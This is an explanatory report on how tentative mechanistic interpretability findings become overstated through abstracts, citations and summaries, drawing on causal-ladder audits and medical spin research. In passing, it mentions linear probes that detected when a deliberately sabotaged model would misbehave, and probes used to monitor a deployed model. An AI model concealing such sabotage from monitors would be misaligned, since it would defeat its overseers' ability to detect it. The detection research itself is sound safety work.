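# How tentative interpretability findings become confident claims through citation and summarisation

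## What is a hedged interpretability finding, and when has it hardened?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and their computations. Engineers decide how a network such as a large language model learns, but nobody specifies what it learns. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well. Researchers can describe what the model does from its inputs and outputs alone. To explain how it does it, interpretability researchers also measure its activations, the numbers that each layer computes from a prompt and passes to the next. Many of them hope this work will make AI systems safer, for instance by exposing deception that can't be detected from a model's answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field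 with that hope in mind and still see a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and controlling it reliably.

A typical interpretability paper reports that some component appears to contribute to some behaviour, in one model, on one family of prompts. Hedges are words that mark a claim as uncertain, such as "may", "suggests" or "preliminary evidence". A claim hardens when someone restates it with more certainty, wider scope or stronger causal meaning. Some hardening is justified because evidence has accumulated, but some happens only because someone shortened a sentence.

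### What the methods can show

Most language models are transformers, which are built from stacked layers. Within these layers, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and other blocks transform it at each position. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular task inside the network. Claims about circuits and about what a model "represents" rest largely on a handful of methods, and the results of each method support weaker claims than they seem to.

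A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. They run labelled sentences through the model, save the activations at one layer and fit the classifier to predict the labels. High accuracy means that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore it, and the probe may have picked up a correlate, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple to read it. In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of BERT, an older language model. A linear probe predicts parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, yet probes of similar capacity also score well on labels that researchers assigned at random. Later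 work on BERT found that how easily a probe could extract a property did not track how much the model's predictions depended on it.

Probes can still be useful as alarms, because an alarm only needs the information to be readable. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that picked out the prompts on which a deliberately sabotaged model would misbehave, scoring above 99%, where 100% is perfect separation.

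Ablation removes or neutralises an internal component to see what the network then does worse. If performance drops, the component mattered for that behaviour on those prompts. If performance doesn't change, the experimenter has learned little, because networks often have redundant pathways and another component may compensate. The circuits researchers find are also seldom complete. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for.

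Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures how the output changes. The result is direct causal evidence, but only about that swap. Treating it as a full explanation requires assuming that the patched components cover every causal pathway, that the patch did not activate a dormant parallel circuit, and that the chosen measure captures the behaviour of interest. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists these assumptions and discusses a circuit found in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. The researchers who found the circuit never stated that it includes every causal pathway, so a reader who calls it the whole mechanism is adding that assumption.

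A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features, which people then try to interpret. An encoder turns an activation vector *h* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, and a decoder turns *z* back into an approximation *ĥ*. In the standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

on average over a large body of text. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises spreading the work over many features, and λ sets the balance. Nothing in the formula rewards agreement with concepts that the model itself uses, and quite different dictionaries of features can score about equally well. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same SAE on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features recur. A good SAE therefore supports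 the statement that here is one workable decomposition of the activations. It does not show that these are the model's concepts.

### The causal rungs

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal inference, sorts causal questions into a ladder of three rungs. The lowest rung, association, is about whether A and B go together. The second, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The highest, the counterfactual, is about whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on the next. Joshi and colleagues work through an example for each rung and also audit published interpretability claims against the ladder.

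Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on layer 12 activations to tell positive from negative text, and it reaches 92% accuracy on held-out examples. The researcher has not altered anything inside the model, so the evidence is correlational. It supports the claim "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not "the model represents sentiment at layer 12", and still less "layer 12 computes sentiment".

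The intervention example uses the indirect-object task, in which the model must identify who receives something. One prompt reads "Mary gave a book to John. Mary gave a pencil to", and the expected next word is "John". The experimenter runs this prompt, runs a second version with the names swapped, and then repeats the first run, replacing the activation of one attention head, 9.6, with its activation from the second run. If the model's answer moves from "John" towards "Mary", the researcher can write that intervening on head 9.6 changes behaviour on this task under the tested conditions. It would go too far to write that head 9.6 is the mechanism, since other routes to the same answer may exist, or to make a claim about all prompts of this kind without testing others.

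A question on the top rung is whether a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" would have produced "Rome" if its layer 5 activations had been those it computes for the Colosseum. Patching lets an experimenter run the same prompt with and without that change, using the same weights. Joshi and colleagues argue that a counterfactual also needs an explicit model of what stays the same when the activation changes, and that a patch's effect can depend on where the patch came from and how strongly the experimenter applied it.

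It seems debatable how much the distinction between interventional and counterfactual claims matters for a machine that can repeat a run exactly, and researchers don't use "necessary" consistently. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, which an ablation can show. Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual about a specific input, which an average over many prompts cannot establish. The distinction between association and intervention is much clearer, because a probing study doesn't change anything in the model.

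### Four things that a restatement can change

Hedges limit what a finding claims, as do the name of the model, the verb and even the article before the noun. A restatement can therefore keep every "may" and still claim more. Suppose a team trains a probe on one small language model and writes: "Preliminary results suggest that in this model, on short template sentences, the subject's number (singular or plural) is decodable from a direction in layer 6." A direction here is a line through the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Each row of the table changes one thing in the wording above it.

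| What changes | New wording | What would have earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty word | "In this model, on short template sentences, the subject's number is decodable from a direction in layer 6." | Repeat runs on fresh sentences, and a comparison with probes fitted to random labels |
| Scope | "In language models, the subject's number is decodable from a direction in the middle layers." | The same result in other models and on ordinary text |
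| Causal strength | "Language models encode the subject's number along a direction in the middle layers." | At the least an intervention: shift the activations along the direction and see whether the model switches between "is" and "are" |
| Uniqueness | "This is the direction along which language models encode the subject's number." | A search that rules out other directions and other pathways |

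Each edit is small, and a copy-editor might welcome it. But the last sentence implies that erasing one direction would leave any language model unable to match verbs to subjects, which the team has not tested.

The causal step is the easiest to miss, because "encodes" means different things to different people. Specialists may use it just as habitual shorthand for "is decodable from", a possibility that Joshi and colleagues concede. A newcomer will probably take it to mean that the model stores the information and uses it, in which case the claim has hardened for that reader even though its wording hasn't changed.

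Scope is also complicated because researchers study particular models, each with a particular architecture, set of starting weights and body of training data, but often want to say something about language models in general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what it would mean for two models to have "the same" circuit. The circuits' parts might perform the same function, sit at the same depth, emerge at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights.

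Trott then tested some of this on attention heads that look back at the immediately preceding word or word fragment, using four sizes of the Pythia model family, each trained from nine random starting points. These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens of text, in both small and larger models. Their position in the network varied considerably more than their timing. The claim that "other models have this head too" can therefore be true of when the head forms but not of where it sits, and authors who generalise should say which they mean.

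### Certainty, and when firmer wording is earned

Hedging is an ordinary part of scientific prose. Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, counted 14.6 hedges per thousand words in 56 research articles from eight disciplines, and attributes three functions to them. A hedge can state precisely how much the author knows, as when "X may cause Y" is more accurate than "X causes Y" because the evidence is incomplete. It can protect the author's reputation if the claim later fails. It can also be a courtesy, presenting the claim as provisional until colleagues accept it. Readers often cannot tell which function a given "may" serves. This complicates measuring hardening by counting hedges, because a summary loses part of the finding when it drops a hedge that expressed precision, but loses nothing about the evidence when it drops a courtesy.

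*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) compares how strongly different sections of a paper state its main result. It draws on Hyland's work to distinguish three kinds of certainty. Epistemic certainty is the extent to which evidence supports a claim, linguistic certainty is how strongly a publication words it, and social certainty is the extent to which other researchers accept it. Authors judge the evidence to decide how strongly to word a claim, presumably hoping that other researchers will accept it. In unwarranted hardening, linguistic certainty rises while epistemic certainty stays the same. Social certainty may then rise too, because most readers see the sentence but never the data.

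The idea that statements shed their qualifiers on the way to becoming facts goes back to *Laboratory Life* (1979), in which Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar described Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute much as an anthropologist would describe a foreign village. They sorted the scientists' statements into five types:

- **Type 1:** a conjecture, of the sort that appears at the end of a paper or in private conversation.
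- **Type 2:** a tentative claim, with qualifiers that draw attention to the evidence or the lack of it.
- **Type 3:** an assertion that still carries a trace of its origin, as in "the structure was reported to be X".
- **Type 4:** the bare assertion of the textbook, "the structure is X".
- **Type 5:** something so familiar that nobody says it, except to a newcomer.

Latour and Woolgar saw the climb as the aim of scientific work rather than a fault, since scientists want colleagues to drop the qualifiers and use the result. Consistent with this, Hyland found that hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in university textbooks from the same disciplines. Latour and Woolgar also warned against judging a statement's status by its grammar alone. Adding a reference can weaken a statement, by reminding readers that somebody in particular made the claim, or strengthen it,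 by showing that the claim has support.

Readers can judge whether a firmer statement is a mistake by checking whether the evidence changed between the two wordings, but not from the wording alone. *Laboratory Life* has examples of firmer wording with and without new evidence. One of the laboratory's scientists tentatively proposed an effect of the hormone somatostatin, and later wrote that other laboratories had confirmed it. The wording grew firmer because new results had come in, as it should after successful replication. The book also follows the citations of one paper from the laboratory, which was cited 62 times between 1974 and 1977. Thirty-one of those citations treated its conclusion as a fact, four papers confirmed it with new data, and one raised doubts. The conclusion may well have been true, but the 31 citations that repeated it without testing it added no evidence to the four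 confirmations.

Anyone applying the test has to look at the experiments as well as the two sentences. The new evidence has to support the specific change in wording. A replication in a second model supports a wider scope, but if it is another probing study, it doesn't support changing "decodable" to "encodes". Restatements that cite only the original paper are the easiest to judge, because they can draw only on the evidence in that paper. Sometimes the original authors hedged more than their data required, out of caution or politeness, so a firmer sentence may fit the evidence better than theirs did.

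A claim can change at each step on its way to a reader. Researchers compress their paper into an abstract, another researcher cites it in half a sentence, and a survey may gather dozens of such half-sentences. A language model may then summarise the survey, or only the abstract, for someone who will read nothing else. Every stage favours brevity, and qualifiers take up space. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a given qualifier has an 80% chance of surviving each of five steps (abstract, citation, survey, machine summary, and the reader's own memory), independently of the others. It then survives all five about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), even if nobody is especially careless. In practice, some claims skip steps, and a writer who goes back to the original paper can restore the qualifier at any point.

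## Do abstracts state findings more strongly than the papers behind them?

The abstract is usually the first place where a finding is shortened. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) collected nearly 45,000 papers from four large machine-learning and language-processing conferences. The papers averaged 12,263 words and their abstracts 177, a ratio of about seventy to one. Abstracts this short have to leave out most of the paper, and they may cut hedges and caveats in proportion to everything else or cut them first.

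Medical researchers have studied this problem the longest. They call it spin, meaning reporting that makes a result look stronger or more favourable than the data justify, whether or not it is deliberate. In *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017) reviewed 35 reports on the subject and sorted the practices into four groups. Authors may make claims that the study's design can't support, such as by using causal language about a non-randomised study. They may recommend a treatment or test more widely than the results allow. They may report selectively, emphasising favourable outcomes and leaving the others out of the abstract. The last group covers other presentational habits, such as calling a non-significant result a "trend" or saying little about side effects.

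One of their examples is a study of a test for histoplasmosis, a fungal infection. The study concluded that the test "appears to be a useful method" and that patients with the lung form of the disease needed further study. The abstract called it "an objective test for histoplasmosis" and omitted the call for further study.

Spin overlaps with hardening, but a reader detects hardening by comparing two wordings of a claim and spin by comparing the wording with the data. If authors overstate a result throughout a paper, the abstract contains spin but states the finding no more strongly than the rest of the paper does.

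### Trials with disappointing results

Spin is relatively easy to spot in clinical trials because researchers normally name a primary outcome, the main measure on which they will judge the treatment. If the treatment makes no statistically significant difference to that outcome, a reader knows roughly what an honest conclusion should be.

Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, examined 616 trial reports from December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clear primary outcome with a non-significant result. Two readers appraised each report for spin, using a piloted standard form. Spin meant any way of writing that played up the treatment's benefit despite the result, or drew attention away from the result, whatever the motive. They found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%), and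 17 abstracts' conclusions dealt only with the treatment's effectiveness. Thirteen reports had spin in the title.

Spin was almost as common in the main texts, whose conclusions had it in 36 of the 72 reports (50%), six fewer than the abstracts. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide: 46–70% for the abstracts and 38–62% for the main texts. The 58% also covers only trials with disappointing results, whose authors had the most reason to use spin, so it is not a rate for medical research in general.

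Chiu and colleagues found much the same across a larger literature. The median share of trials with spin was 56.8% for abstracts and 56.5% for main texts, although individual figures ranged from under 10% to 100%. The two medians come from partly different sets of trials, because many of the reports examined only abstracts or only main texts. Abstracts and main texts may differ more in the severity of spin than in its frequency. Eight reports graded the conclusions of trials with non-significant or inconclusive results, and found "high" spin, such as a conclusion that expressed no uncertainty, in 30% of abstracts and 22% of main texts. Industry funding made no clear difference.

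Recent reviews don't agree on a typical rate either. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts of Allergy and Immunology* reports spin in 35 of 66 trials with non-significant outcomes, close to the figure for 2006. *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin* reports a share of 97%, while *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* reports nearly 8%. Some of this spread presumably comes from differences in what the coders count as spin. The physiotherapy checklist, for instance, includes failing to mention the treatment's adverse events, a serious omission but not quite an inflated claim.

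The medical evidence gives little support to the idea that abstracts routinely overstate carefully written papers. Recent studies that checked both found spin at least as often in the main texts. *Spin in Systematic Reviews of Rehabilitation Journals Was High Prevalence* (2025) covers 200 reviews and finds spin in 75.5% of the abstracts and 77.0% of the main texts. *Spin in Randomized Controlled Trials in Obstetrics and Gynecology* finds it in about a third of the abstracts and a somewhat larger share of the main texts. Spin in an abstract can still do more harm, because many clinicians read only the abstract, and in one experiment it swayed even cancer researchers.

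### What abstracts leave out

Studies of clinical prediction models are closer to interpretability research. These models estimate a patient's risk of some outcome, and researchers increasingly build them with machine learning. A model should pass external validation, a test on patients whose data wasn't used to build it, before anyone relies on it.

Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards*, examined 152 such studies from 2018 and 2019. Twenty-one abstracts recommended the model for daily practice, 20 of them without external validation. Recommending clinical use without external validation was more common in the main text, where 74 of 133 studies did so, perhaps simply because there was more room. But when reporting how well a model distinguished patients with the outcome from those without it, 75% of abstracts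 gave no margin of error, compared with 65% of main texts.

Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared abstracts and main texts more closely in *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*. They reviewed 62 cancer studies from 2019 and recorded, among other things, what each study's authors thought should be done with the model next.

| Recommended next step | Abstracts | Main texts |
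|---|---|---|
| Use the model in clinical practice | 12 | 11 |
| Validate it in a different setting or population | 4 | 21 |
| Other further study | 6 | 23 |
| Unclear or not reported | 40 | 7 |

The abstracts kept the advice to use the model but mostly dropped the advice to test it first. The 12 abstracts and the 11 main texts may not come from the same papers, but the contrast with the second row is clear. Chiu and colleagues cite a similar pattern in trials of wound care, where 32 of 43 reports gave at least one non-significant outcome in the main text but only 12 did so in the abstract.

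An abstract can state a finding more strongly than the paper does even if it copies the main claim word for word from the conclusion, because it may leave out the qualification in the next sentence.

Dhiman and colleagues also looked for strong words that the evidence did not justify, such as "superior" and "accurate", and found them in 17 abstracts, 15 results sections, 14 discussions and 9 conclusions. The numbers are similar, but an abstract is much shorter than a discussion, so such words appear more often per page in abstracts.

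### Asking a language model to compare the sections

Reading papers by hand limits these reviews to a few dozen or a few hundred at a time. Thelwall used OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS 120B to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI, in fields from agronomy and chemistry to the humanities. The model first stated each article's main result, so that its ratings would concern a single claim. It then rated how strongly the author made that claim in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions, from 1 (very weak) to 10 (very strong).

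The discussion had the lowest average score in six of the eight journals. In the other two, the humanities and social science journals, abstracts, discussions and conclusions scored about the same. In some journals the conclusions were bolder than the abstracts. Discussions probably scored lower because that is where authors put their doubts and limitations. An abstract may therefore be no bolder than the paper's own conclusion, but someone who reads only the abstract misses those doubts.

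The result has several limitations. Thelwall could use only articles with scores for all three sections, which excluded more than half of the articles in seven of the journals and left only 193 from the humanities. The model gave all three ratings in one pass with access to the whole article, so the ratings aren't independent. Thelwall did not compare them with human ratings, reasoning that the study was about how language models read papers. That is fair for the study's purpose, but human readers might not notice the same gap. Thelwall also asked the model how strongly the author made the claim, not whether the claim was too strong.

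*Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites the eight-journal analysis as evidence that authors in the sciences usually word their claims more firmly in the abstract than in the discussion. That is a reasonable summary, but the citing sentence omits the qualifier that a language model did the judging.

### Are abstracts becoming less cautious?

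Jang and colleagues compared newer abstracts with older ones, not with the papers behind them. They split their collection of papers from four conferences at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave 16,754 papers before and 28,192 after. They put ICLR 2023 papers in the earlier group because the submission deadline was in September 2022. They counted ten hedging words: "may", "might", "could", "possibly", "potentially", "suggest", "indicate", "appear", "seem" and "likely". The rate of these words fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words. The rate of assertive words such as "show", "prove" and "outperform" barely changed, from 9.29 to 9.25.

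Abstracts averaged 177 words in both periods, so the fall of nearly a quarter amounts to going from one hedge in every three abstracts to only one in every four. Even in the earlier period, most abstracts had none of these words. The p-value is below 10⁻⁶³, mainly because the collection is so large. Jang and colleagues report an effect size of r = −0.081, which means that an abstract drawn at random from the earlier period has a higher rate of hedging than one drawn from the later period about 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

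Jang and colleagues suspect that language models caused the fall in hedging. They argue that if researchers had become bolder, assertive words should also have become more common, whereas a model polishing a draft might remove the hedges and leave the rest alone. The guess is reasonable, but changing norms could also discourage "may" without encouraging "prove". The comparison has no control group, and the collection does not record who used a language model.

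The papers also grew almost 50% longer between the two periods, and about a third of the later ones come from ICML and EMNLP, two conferences missing from the earlier period. The change in conferences can't fully explain the drop in hedging, because hedging also fell within NeurIPS (by 31.1%) and within ICLR (by 20.7%). But the selection of papers within a conference may have changed too. The number from ICLR drops from 3,783 for 2023 to 2,258 for 2024, which could happen if, say, the later years left out rejected submissions. Hedges were also already becoming rarer in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021, according to a count of 2,652 articles that Thelwall cites.

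A rough calculation also suggests that language models are not the only cause. Jang and colleagues cite an estimate that models had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share held throughout the later period and the other abstracts hedged as much as before, models would have had to delete practically every hedge from the abstracts they modified to produce a fall of 22.8%. The true share was probably higher by 2025, and may have been higher at these conferences all along, so models could still be the only cause.

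The strength of the causal claim varies within the paper. In the analysis and discussion, the fall "is consistent with" language models stripping out caution. The abstract describes the results as "suggesting that" writing with a model's help produces more confident prose. The introduction goes further, calling them "the first large-scale empirical evidence" that it does.

### How far this carries over to interpretability

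None of these studies examined interpretability papers as a group. The *SciZoom* collection includes 655 papers with "interpretability" as a keyword, but Jang and colleagues did not break down hedging by topic.

The medical method doesn't transfer easily, because interpretability researchers rarely specify an outcome in advance. A team might examine every layer of a model with several kinds of prompt and write up the cleanest result. A reader who sees only that result can't tell whether it was the aim of the study or the best of fifty attempts. Studies of clinical prediction models pose the same problem, since they seldom have a published protocol. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) therefore reserves the term "spin practice" for cases where a reader can point to a mismatch between the findings and the authors' description of them. It calls anything that merely prevents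 the reader from checking a "facilitator" of spin, which includes selective reporting when there is no protocol. The same distinction would suit interpretability. If an abstract describes a circuit and the paper never mentions how many candidates the team discarded, the omission would be a facilitator, because readers can't check whether the result was spun.

Two forms of spin in medical abstracts have close counterparts in interpretability. One is causal language. Chiu and colleagues cite a study of 128 abstracts from non-randomised research in which this was the most common kind of spin, appearing in 53% of them. An author who writes that a treatment "increases" survival, having only observed that treated patients lived longer, makes much the same leap as one who trains a probe and writes that a layer "encodes" sentiment.

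The other is a claim that reaches beyond the cases tested, which *SPIN-PM* calls misleading transportability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) provides evidence from a neighbouring field. It audits academic papers that evaluate AI models, and estimates that 52.5% of abstracts turn a finding about particular models into a claim about a whole class. It gives the invented example of a clinical study that tests one small model, with a bare prompt and no tools, and reports that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". Interpretability researchers face the same temptation to generalise, but evaluation papers can't show how often they do so.

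Counting hedging words is a poor way to check whether an abstract overstates a paper's findings. Suppose a team removed an attention head and saw accuracy fall on the prompts it tested, but wrote that removing the head "may reduce accuracy". Deleting "may" would make the sentence more accurate, as long as it specified those prompts, but the number of hedging words would fall. That number would stay the same if an author strengthened the claim by changing "is decodable from" to "encodes" or dropping "in GPT-2 Small".

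A better measure would compare each claim with the evidence for it. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to read a machine-learning paper's abstract, methods and results and rate the overclaiming from 1 to 10. *RIGOURATE* (2026) aims to measure how far the rest of a paper supports the claims in its abstract and introduction, on the view that such claims are seldom false but often go further than the evidence. Both approaches depend on language models for at least part of the reading, and a model that treats "decodable" and "encodes" as synonyms will miss the overstatements that matter most in this report.

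Checking an abstract against the prose of its own paper is easier, but it misses overstatements that appear in both. This matters a good deal in interpretability, where authors tend to use similar wording in the abstract and the body.

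## Do interpretability papers claim more than their methods show?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study comparing authors' wording with their experiments, in which they scored individual claims from interpretability papers against Pearl's causal ladder. In their *Position* paper, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether authors state the identification assumptions behind their causal claims.

### Scoring the gap

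The pilot study covers 186 claims from 50 papers that appeared between 2021 and 2026 as preprints or at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Each claim received two numbers, a method rung for the highest rung the experiment can support and a claim rung for the rung the wording implies.

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1, association | Probing, recording which SAE features activate | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
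| 2, intervention | Activation patching, ablation | "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3, counterfactual | Tests that a component is necessary or a mechanism unique | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

The gap between them is

gap = max(0, claim rung − method rung)

so a claim that understates its evidence scores zero, not a negative number.

Suppose a team trains a linear probe to read the tense of a sentence from layer 8 and writes "the model encodes tense at layer 8". Probing is on rung 1 and "encodes" is on rung 3, so the gap is max(0, 3 − 1) = 2. If the team had written "tense is decodable from layer 8", the claim would also be on rung 1 and the gap would be 0. A team that ablated some attention heads, saw accuracy fall and wrote "these heads perform the task" would have a gap of 1.

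One claim came from a conceptual analysis with no experiment to score, which left 185. Of these, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, 76 (41.1%) of one rung and 23 (12.4%) of two. The 95% interval for the share with a gap is about 44% to 63%, which Joshi and colleagues calculated by resampling whole papers because claims from the same paper are not independent. A typical one-rung gap was a patching result described with words like "performs" or "the circuit". A two-rung gap is only possible when observational evidence is described in top-rung language, so 23 of the 36 claims that rested on observational methods, nearly two thirds, had the largest possible gap.

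Papers that set out to discover circuits had the highest average gap rate, 0.64. Applied papers had the lowest, 0.35, though there were only seven applied papers. One of these, on probes for monitoring a deployed model, is an example of good practice. Its claims, such as "probes fail to generalise", are about how a tool performed rather than what the model does internally.

The gap rate was 53.3% for claims in abstracts and 52.9% for claims elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a field-wide habit of wording, not a result of pressure to save space. The clinical trials similarly contained spin about as often in their main texts as in their abstracts. But only 51 of the claims in Joshi and colleagues' sample came from outside an abstract, so a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. If the rates are similar, a reader who goes from the abstract to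 the full paper will mostly find the same strong verbs.

### How much depends on the coder

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read the papers, picked out the claims and assigned the rungs. Joshi and colleagues wrote the definitions and reviewed worked examples. A check of 43 claims against the original papers left 84% unchanged, and most corrections concerned where in the paper a claim appeared.

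Seven models, including Opus 4.5 itself, then coded all 186 claims with the same codebook. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the method rung but 0.56 for both the claim rung and the gap, below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance. All seven models agreed on the claim rung for only about a third of the claims. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model, with a median of 50.5%.

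Even with Opus 4.5 as the coder both times, the share of claims with gaps was 53.5% in the original interactive session and 41.9% with a single fixed prompt. The lower figure falls outside the 95% interval, which accounts for the choice of papers but not the choice of coder. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of the results, and the decimal place adds little information.

The scoring also placed no method in the sample on rung 3, the top rung. Opus 4.5 put the methods behind 36 claims on rung 1 and those behind the other 150 on rung 2. Any claim with a top-rung word therefore had a gap, however good the experiment was, so the headline figure is close to a count of how often authors use words like "encodes", "performs" and "the circuit".

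It is therefore important to put those words on the right rung, but Joshi and colleagues place "encodes" inconsistently. They put it on rung 3 in their codebook. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that claiming encoding requires knowing that the model uses the information, and that an intervention would settle this, which suggests rung 2. Their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association, which is rung 1. The probe for tense would therefore have a gap of two, one or zero, depending on which of these passages the coder followed.

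In the codebook, Joshi and colleagues also told the models to ignore hedges, so "may encode" counts as "encodes". They chose this rule to measure what a hurried reader, such as a policymaker skimming the abstract, could take away. *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies* (2026), an analysis of medical abstracts, instead groups "may cause" with correlational statements. If the coder's notes are complete, that rule would have made little difference here. The coder noted an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap, and counting those three as having no gap would lower the rate from 53.5% to 51.9%.

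The pilot study therefore measures verbs and articles, but not whether hedges are lost. A paper that says "the circuit" in its abstract and acknowledges in its discussion that other circuits may exist gets the same score as one that never mentions the possibility. The study also doesn't follow claims from one text to another, so it can't show hardening, where a restatement goes further than the original. At most, it shows that many claims are already strongly worded in the original papers.

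Joshi and colleagues explicitly warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. In one of their examples that supports this warning, a paper they don't name describes "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm that a network had learned. The wording goes beyond the method, but several groups have independently replicated the findings.

### Validation and identification

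A paper with carefully chosen verbs can still leave out the assumptions that its causal claim needs. Lin and Liu take their standard from econometrics, where researchers who claim that one thing causes another are expected to explain why their data single out that explanation. Economists call this identification. Lin and Liu, whose slogan is "validation is not identification", complain that interpretability researchers tend to offer validation instead, meaning a score that shows the proposed mechanism behaving as predicted.

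*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes the GPT-2 Small circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence, illustrates the difference with a hypothetical model. The model has two identical circuits that run in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. A researcher who finds one of them can switch off everything else and the model will perform as well as before, so the circuit gets a perfect score on this test, called faithfulness. Yet the researcher has found only half of the mechanism, and removing that half from the full model would not change its answers.

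Interventions on SAE features raise a similar problem. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) explains that a researcher may change a model's output by altering a feature without having shown how the unaltered model computes that output. The survey assesses published claims one at a time instead of giving each paper an overall score. For each claim, it sets out the reported evidence, what that evidence supports and what further tests a broader claim would need. This is slower than matching verbs to rungs, but it can distinguish sound claims from unsound ones within the same paper.

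Lin and Liu's first audit used a single coder and covered ten papers that were deliberately chosen, not randomly sampled. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so in part. The remaining two, which did separate them, were both critiques of validation methods.

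For a second audit, two people independently coded thirty papers using only titles, abstracts and details such as the venue and year. They again found no section on identification assumptions, but such a section would be in the main text, which they didn't read, so this result was almost guaranteed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they did not recode full texts, yet they describe the missing sections as the robust finding of the larger audit. The evidence that main texts lack these sections comes only from the ten papers.

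The coders also disagreed often. They agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.26. They agreed 77% of the time on whether a paper substituted validation for identification, with a kappa of 0.43. Lin and Liu counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as making this substitution, depending on how they resolved the disagreements.

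Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement about disclosure strengthens their case, because clear statements of assumptions would have been easy to code. That may be so, but two people judging a whole paper from its abstract could also disagree because they had too little information or because the coding rules were vague. Low agreement doesn't show which explanation is right, and it makes the count less reliable whichever one is.

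### Checking the audit against its sources

The ten-paper audit depends on accurate descriptions of its papers, but Lin and Liu misdescribe three of them. The first is the circuit paper. The second, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), used SAEs to find interpretable features. The third, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for individual neurons.

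| Paper | Lin and Liu's description | What the paper reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Found features in GPT-2 and assumed that they were atomic, meaning indivisible | Found features in a one-layer transformer and saw them split as the dictionary grew |
| Wang and colleagues | Patched 10 attention heads and never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways | Found a circuit of 26 heads and tested for backups and parallel circuits |
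| Huang and colleagues | Ablated single neurons and assumed that these were the right causal units | Swapped activations between inputs and concluded that single neurons are not the best unit |

The mistake about GPT-2 is easy to confirm, because Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and even the smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers. It is an ordinary citation error, though awkward in a paper that audits other people's claims, and Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on it.

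Bricken and colleagues had already published some evidence against indivisible features, although Lin and Liu write that the sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers could not have anticipated the later evidence. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes and found that a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three features when the dictionary grew from 512 entries to 4,096. They took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description, and wrote that the question of the correct number of features may not be well posed. But they also conjectured that there may be an idealised set of "true features", and thought their results suggested that features exist beyond individual models.

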